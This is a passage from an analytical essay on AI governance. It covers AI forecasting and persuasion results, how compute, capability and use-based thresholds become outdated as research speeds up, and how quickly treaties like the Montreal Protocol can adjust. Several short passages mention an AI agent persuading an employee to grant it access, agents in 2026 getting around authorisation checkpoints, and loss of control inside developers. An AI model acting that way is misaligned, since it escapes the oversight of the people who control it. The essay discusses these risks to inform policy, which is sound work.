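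Whether that refutes the prediction depends partly on the scoring. On each question, Metaculus compares the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome with the average of the other forecasters' logarithms, and multiplies the difference by 100. If an event happens and you gave it 80 per cent while everyone else gave it 60, you earn

100 × (ln 0.8 − ln 0.6) ≈ 29 points.

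A forecaster's total is the sum of their points on all the questions, so answering many questions and updating often helps. Suppose one entrant averages 10 points on 100 questions and another averages 20 points on 40. The first wins by 1,000 points to 800, although the second was further ahead of the field on the questions both answered. A machine has an advantage in such a contest because it can keep answering and updating without getting bored, and it might win without being a better forecaster than the best people.

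The human entrants also compete as individuals. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about trained people, "particularly teams", and especially teams with simple automated tools. A combined forecast from many good forecasters usually beats nearly all of their individual forecasts, so it is much harder to beat. The cup's questions are not all geopolitical, and one win in one season could be partly luck. The win is therefore evidence against the idea that AI would stay behind skilled individuals, but it doesn't show that AI is meaningfully better than a good team.

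AI may never forecast much better than the best humans. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, advises against expecting miracles so far, but suggests that the room for improvement varies with the question. The result of a sports match is largely chance, while whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 might involve very little chance, and someone who understood both AI and economics well enough could perhaps nearly work it out. If that is right, a tournament of short-term questions could miss the kind of forecasting at which a superhuman system would stand out.

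The result on persuasion is more damaging to Narayanan and Kapoor, though the experiments tested a slightly different claim. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues at AISI and the University of Oxford, reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The humans in the comparison were about as well trained in persuasion as people get, since they do it for a living or win competitions at it.

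The difficulty is that the prediction is about people acting "against their own self-interest". Debaters change what people believe, which may not harm the listener. A donation costs money, so it comes closer to the prediction, but people who give to charity usually approve of the cause and may be glad they gave. Persuading someone to hand over their savings to a fraudster, or to give an AI system access that their employer has forbidden, differs from both because the person has a reason to resist and may have been warned.

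| | Prediction (2025) | Forecasting result | Persuasion result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | Trained people, above all teams with tools | Individual tournament entrants | Champion debaters and professional canvassers |
| Task | Geopolitical events; action against self-interest | Mixed questions on current events | Changing opinions; donating real money |
| Margin | No meaningful advantage for AI | First place in one season | Nearly three times as effective at raising donations |

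Still, the persuasion result undermines the reason for the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to gain little because they thought trained people were already near the limit of persuasion. A nearly threefold advantage over professionals at raising money shows that those professionals were far from it. People might be much closer to the limit when the request is against the listener's interests, but the essay offers no evidence of this.

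An AI agent inside a developer would need to convince only one employee with the right permissions, not the public, that a new experiment required wider access. An employee who was behind schedule might agree easily. A company can make this harder by requiring two people to approve such requests, but that would slow the research, and the rule will help less if the same argument convinces both people.

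## Which targets of international rules would move, and how fast

A rule that two people must approve any expansion of an agent's access doesn't depend on how capable the agent is, so nobody has to rewrite it when a better model arrives. But most of the rules that governments have passed or proposed for AI depend on something that changes, such as an amount of computing, a level of skill or a list of uses. Faster research would make some of these rules go out of date much sooner than others.

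### Training compute

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU AI Act requires a developer who trains a model with more than 10^25 operations to assess and reduce the systemic risks the model may pose and to report serious incidents, on top of the duties that apply to every general-purpose model. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. Some proposed treaties would go further and ban training above a ceiling. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or ways of verifying them, and the four that give figures set ceilings ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

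Governments use compute because they can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls it a proxy for capabilities and risks. The proxy gets worse every year, because developers learn to reach the same capability with less computing. If the computing needed falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that needs 10^25 operations today will need

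10^25 / g^t

after t years. If g is 3, it will need about 1.1 × 10^24 after two years, a ninth of the EU's threshold. If g is 16, it will need about 3.9 × 10^22, less than half a per cent of the threshold.

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others on language models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from raw text. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the paper's result as a halving of the compute needed for a given level of performance every 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That interval is equivalent to a 1.8- to 6.3-fold reduction per year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range.

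The sixteenfold rate is the low end of the range of 16 to 60 in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence development. Its estimate uses models from 2023 to 2025 and includes improvements made after pretraining. One commenter on the post on LessWrong, an online forum, thought a 16- to 26-fold annual fall in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was reasonable or slightly high, but that it overstated the underlying progress.

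In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated about 6 times a year, with a range from 1 to 50. They combined 1,324 benchmark scores into a single capability scale, then estimated how much capability rises when only compute increases. Only three families of Meta's Llama models had enough data for the second step, and they implied yearly factors of about 4, 5 and 20. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

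Even a perfect measure of progress in algorithms might understate the problem for a regulator. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, which learn from the output of a larger model, because they wanted to isolate the effect of better methods. But a distilled model can be as dangerous as one trained from scratch, and a computing threshold may miss it unless the rule also counts the computing that went into the larger model.

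Compute thresholds are the target most exposed to faster research, because AI researchers work to improve training efficiency, among other things. If the pace doubles, each year brings two years' worth of gains, so a yearly factor of 3 becomes 9 and a factor of 16 becomes 256. A capability that needs 10^25 training operations today would then need a tenth of that in 13 months instead of 25 if the original factor was 3, or in 5 months instead of 10 if it was 16.

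But the decline may not be smooth. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attribute 72 per cent of the gains they measured, in logarithmic terms, to the switch from an older kind of neural network to the transformer. They also found much smaller gains for small models. If they are right, automated researchers could make many minor improvements without weakening the threshold much, until they find one as large as the switch to the transformer.

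Lawmakers also have to decide what the threshold is for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, the EU would have to raise its threshold to 2.5 × 10^26 after two years to pick out only the largest runs. It would have to lower the threshold to 1.1 × 10^24 over the same period to keep catching the same dangerous capability, even at the slower rate of efficiency gains. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26, which would spare smaller developers but let more capable models through.

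Two thresholds could serve both purposes. The strictest proposal in *How to Catch a GPU*, by Scher and colleagues, would ban training above 10^24 operations and license or monitor training between 10^22 and 10^24. A capability that needs 10^25 operations today would stay above the lower threshold for about two and a half years if efficiency improved sixteenfold a year, and for more than six years if it improved threefold a year.

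*Beyond Training* (2026) finds that neither the AI Act nor the revoked American order attaches any duty to inference, the computing a model uses when it runs. Developers can therefore stay below a training threshold and still get better results by letting a model work longer on each problem.

Tadepalli proposes that governments who want to slow AI down should aim at efficiency itself. In his model, AI can speed up AI research by taking over more of the tasks, or by doing more work per unit of computing on the tasks it can already do. An acceleration that sustains itself without more computers or staff needs enough progress on both, and efficiency is the more likely bottleneck. He compares its growth with the growth of research effort, both in logarithmic units per year:

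0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07.

A result above 1 means that each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles efficiency, which is enough to keep the loop going. Lowering the ratio by about 6 per cent would therefore rule out an intelligence explosion in the model.

No regulator could be that precise. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio runs from 0.45 to 2.52, and the model leaves out the computing that researchers need for experiments. Efficiency is also largely know-how, which inspectors can't count as they could count chips. Measuring efficiency progress would still be valuable, because in Tadepalli's analysis, learning its true rate would remove 45 per cent of the model's uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning all the other inputs together. Negotiators also need that rate to decide where to set a compute threshold and how often to change it.

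### Dangerous capabilities

A rule tied to a dangerous capability does not weaken when training gets cheaper. The main existing examples are company policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has covered cybersecurity and biological threats since its first version in December 2023. Under the framework, a capability is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones.

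OpenAI's models have moved through these levels quickly. In its system card of 5 February 2026, the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. Just under seven months later, on 1 September, *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra the company's first Critical model. If research had been twice as fast, the gap might have been three and a half months. This is only one interval, and OpenAI made both classifications itself. It also applied the High label as a precaution, so GPT-5.3-Codex may not quite have reached that level.

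The list of dangers changed much less over a longer period. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and began tracking AI's ability to improve itself. It dropped persuasion because it judged that the danger didn't belong there, which had little to do with research speed. That decision looks less wise since Hackenburg and colleagues found AI out-persuading professionals. A treaty could likewise list the dangers in its text and leave testers to determine when a model reaches one. Faster research would mean models reached them sooner, but the list would need changing only when someone identified a new kind of danger.

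The tests themselves would need replacing more often. AISI has already run out of cyber tasks hard enough to measure the best models. Sarma and colleagues warn against using thresholds to trigger an automatic response. AI systems have passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks meant to last for years, and no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. People find it hard to define a threshold in advance, and they argue about its significance when a model reaches it, much as Cotra and Anthropic disagree over whether AI has "dramatically" accelerated research.

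They would still base security rules on capabilities, since a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern before anyone can buy it. One way to reconcile these two positions would be to require an immediate outside evaluation when a model is suspected of crossing a capability threshold, and have governments decide on restrictions afterwards.

Competition can also weaken company thresholds. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A developer facing reckless competitors might consider that reasonable, but it allows the least careful company to lower the standard for the others. A treaty that bound all of them would remove this reason for relaxing requirements.

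### Uses and sectors

The normal-technology view is strongest for the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, which cover areas such as employment, law enforcement and the courts. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), the Act requires a formal assessment that such a system meets the rules, human oversight and extensive technical documentation before the system goes on sale. A biased system for sorting job applications can't reject anyone until an employer uses it, so slow adoption delays the harm as well as the benefit.

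The Act's history shows that such a list can last. When the European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, it named eight areas of high-risk use, and all eight were still there when the law entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT came out between those dates, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models, including the compute threshold, but they did not have to rethink whether hiring or policing was a sensitive use of AI.

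The delays in applying these rules come more from institutions than from research. The main duties were to apply in August 2026, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices a year later. In July 2026 the National Law Review (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*) reported that the EU had postponed the main duties to 2 December 2027 and the product duties to 2 August 2028. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance.

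A sixteen-month delay matters less for rules on AI use than it would for a compute threshold. If European firms adopted AI at the recent American rate of about half a percentage point a month, the share using it would rise by eight percentage points during the delay. In that time, the computing needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 4 at the threefold annual rate, or about 40 at the sixteenfold rate.

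But this comparison assumes that people use AI in the ways regulators anticipated. Whether the high-risk duties apply depends largely on the purpose for which a provider supplies a system. A personnel officer who pastes fifty applications into an ordinary chatbot is using AI for hiring without buying a hiring product, much as Alexander's colleagues use it for medicine without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it. Adoption could also start late and then spread quickly. In that case the list of uses would probably still be right, but regulators would have far more systems to inspect at once.

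*Bounding the Black Box* objects that no major framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. That vagueness makes the law hard to enforce but also helps it last. A numerical limit on a hiring system's errors would be easier to check, but it might look far too lax after three years of better models.

### What developers do inside their own companies

Duties to protect models from theft, report serious incidents and admit outside evaluators apply to weak models as well as strong ones, so these rules are the least likely to go out of date if research speeds up. Developers will need better security as their models become more valuable and attackers more capable, but lawmakers don't have to rewrite the security duty each time.

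If the critics are right, the most important rules are those that cover developers' internal use of AI. Loss of control could begin inside a developer before it sells anything, as the incidents of 2026 showed on a small scale. Rules that apply only when a product reaches the market would then come too late. *Beyond Training* notes that the AI Act has exemptions for internal deployment. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, comes closer to what the critics want. It requires large developers to give the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

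Some details of such laws do go out of date. If research doubles in speed, a 15-day deadline will allow as much progress as a month did before. The Californian law's coverage of developers also depends partly on compute, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, so its scope can shrink as training becomes more efficient, even if its duties remain sensible. A test based on a company's spending on AI research would avoid this problem, though it could miss a small laboratory that makes a cheap breakthrough.

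Outside evaluation matters because outsiders often cannot check companies' claims. In May 2026 Google said that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, point out that the "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long. Google did not release the prompt, the code or the logs, so outsiders could not tell whether the agents had copied an existing system. METR got much better access at Anthropic, but Anthropic decided what readers could see. A treaty that requires outside evaluation would also have to specify who may withhold the results and from whom.

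Evaluators must work faster if developers do. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and if research were much faster, their report might describe models the company had already replaced. Continuous monitoring would help. Sarma and colleagues want developers to track how much of their research AI is doing, in formats they could later share. They expect individual companies to resist, because the figures could help competitors or attract regulators, so companies may need to agree on this jointly or have governments bring them together.

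Developers can also limit what their agents may do and know. Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that such limits are useful at any level of intelligence. He simulated agents that make discoveries by testing one idea after another. A more intelligent agent chooses better ideas but can't make the tests run faster. When all the tests were quick and digital, a highly intelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When some steps also required authorisation, its advantage fell to 2.8 times, because both agents waited equally long for permission.

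That result depends on agents waiting at the checkpoints, which the simulation assumes they do. Some agents in 2026 got around their checkpoints. Luuk also accepts that the protection is weaker in purely digital work, which includes much of AI research. So a rule requiring authorisation can stay valid for years while becoming harder to enforce.

| Target | What makes it go out of date | How fast it has moved | Sensitivity to research speed |
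|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More efficient training, distillation, more computing at inference | Perhaps 3 to 16 times a year or more, poorly measured | Very high |
| Date at which a model reaches a listed danger | Better models | From High to Critical in cybersecurity in seven months | High |
| List of dangerous capabilities | New kinds of danger, or second thoughts about old ones | OpenAI changed part of its list after sixteen months | Low, unless research reveals new dangers |
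| Uses and sectors | Adoption in new settings, informal use | The EU's eight areas lasted from 2021 to 2024 | Low at first, possibly higher once adoption speeds up |
| Developers' internal conduct | Deadlines that become too long, outdated definitions of who is covered | Little change in the basic duties | Low for the duties, higher for the details |

### How long international instruments take

An outdated target is much less of a problem if governments can change it quickly. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, was designed so that its parties can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without renegotiating the treaty. They try to reach consensus, but a two-thirds majority is enough if it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The new limits bind every party, normally six months after official notice, and no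 national parliament has to ratify them.

The parties used this power almost at once. The original treaty would have halved the production of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century. In June 1990 governments agreed to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for developed countries forward to 1996. Adding new chemicals to the list takes longer because countries must ratify an amendment. The Kigali Amendment of October 2016, which added a group of greenhouse gases, entered into force in January 2019.

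The table compares this with the Chemical Weapons Convention and the AI Act and shows how much the computing needed for a fixed capability would fall over each period.

| Instrument | Period | Length | Fall at 3 times a year | Fall at 16 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Signature to entry into force, 1993–1997 | 4.3 years | About 110 times | About 150,000 times |
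| EU AI Act | Proposal to entry into force, 2021–2024 | 3.3 years | About 37 times | About 9,000 times |
| Montreal Protocol | Signature to entry into force, 1987–1989 | 1.3 years | About 4 times | About 36 times |
| Montreal Protocol's first adjustment | Agreement to entry into force, 1990–1991 | 8 months | About 2 times | About 7 times |

The pacing objection is therefore very strong against a compute threshold fixed in the text of a treaty that takes as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention did. It is much weaker, at least at the slower rate, against a threshold that governments can adjust in eight months. If research doubled in speed, the fall over those eight months would be a factor of about 4.5 at the slower rate and 45 at the faster one. Eight months is also slightly longer than OpenAI's models took to go from High to Critical, so even the Montreal procedure would be too slow for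 deciding what to do about each new model. An agency with standing authority to test models and issue instructions would have to make those decisions.

An adjustment procedure also works only if governments use it. Under the AI Act, the Commission can change the compute threshold by a delegated act, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) praises because it does not need full parliamentary approval. But the threshold was still 10^25 in September 2026, two years after the Act entered into force, and the Act contains no formula to change it automatically. Negotiators could instead make the threshold fall by a fixed factor every year unless governments vote to stop it. They would still need to agree on the factor, and estimates of AI's training efficiency differ by more than a factor of ten. Governments did not have this problem with ozone-destroying chemicals, because they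 could measure how much of each chemical a country produced.

The sociologist Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office in 2022, argues in *Disrupting the Disruption Narrative* (2025) that law need not always trail behind technology. She says companies sometimes create the gap themselves, as ride-hailing firms did when they claimed that taxi rules did not apply to them. Governments can apply existing law immediately, as American officials did in 2022 when they issued guidance on how disability law covers hiring software. Where new rules are necessary, Nelson wants governments to revise them in numbered versions, as software companies do. Her argument is strongest for familiar harms such as discrimination. Existing law helps less with an AI system that outsiders do not know exists, because someone first has to require the developer to disclose it.

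### What each side would have negotiators do

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience and on harms in particular sectors, and to avoid restrictions designed for superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they warned that drastic measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. For example, limiting advanced models to a few licensed companies would concentrate power in those companies and leave everyone else dependent on them.

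Kapoor and Narayanan added in May 2026 that such measures tend to escalate, because failed restrictions lead to stricter ones. They ask supporters to say in advance where they would stop. They also fear that powers created for this emergency could become permanent.

Those who expect a rapid change in risk worry more about acting too late. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to agree on how to share power before anyone has a decisive lead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes making access to the most advanced chips conditional on joining a system of regulation, which would give countries a reason to take part and make secret training runs harder. The treaties with strict ceilings on training go furthest. If their supporters are right about loss of control, governments may be unable to correct a mistake afterwards.

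Sarma and colleagues do not think either side can win this argument by pointing to the consequences of being wrong. Preparing too little could leave governments with dangerous systems and no safeguards. But the possibility of catastrophe can be used to justify almost any precaution, and the harm from excessive regulation is easy to overlook because nobody can count the discoveries it prevented. They recommend measures that would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, including employing technical experts in government, testing models independently, tracking capabilities and maintaining international forums where governments can coordinate.

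Both camps already support some of these measures. Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency requirements, audits and safe harbours (legal protection for researchers who test companies' models for dangers) as common ground with people who consider AI abnormal. In May 2026 they complained that none of this had yet led to concrete US federal action. They also accept voluntary testing before release. Incident reporting and protection against theft should be acceptable to both sides too, since they would be worth having even if research slowed down.

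A compute threshold can also suit both views, depending on what happens when a developer crosses it. If the developer must file a report and undergo an outside evaluation, a threshold that is too low creates some unnecessary paperwork, so governments can set it low enough to account for years of better algorithms. If crossing it triggers a ban, a threshold that low would prohibit a lot of harmless research. The critics can fairly object that a report does not stop a dangerous training run. A treaty could partly meet that objection by letting governments order a pause when an evaluation finds a listed danger, but negotiators would have to agree on that power, and on who could use it, before the first such case.
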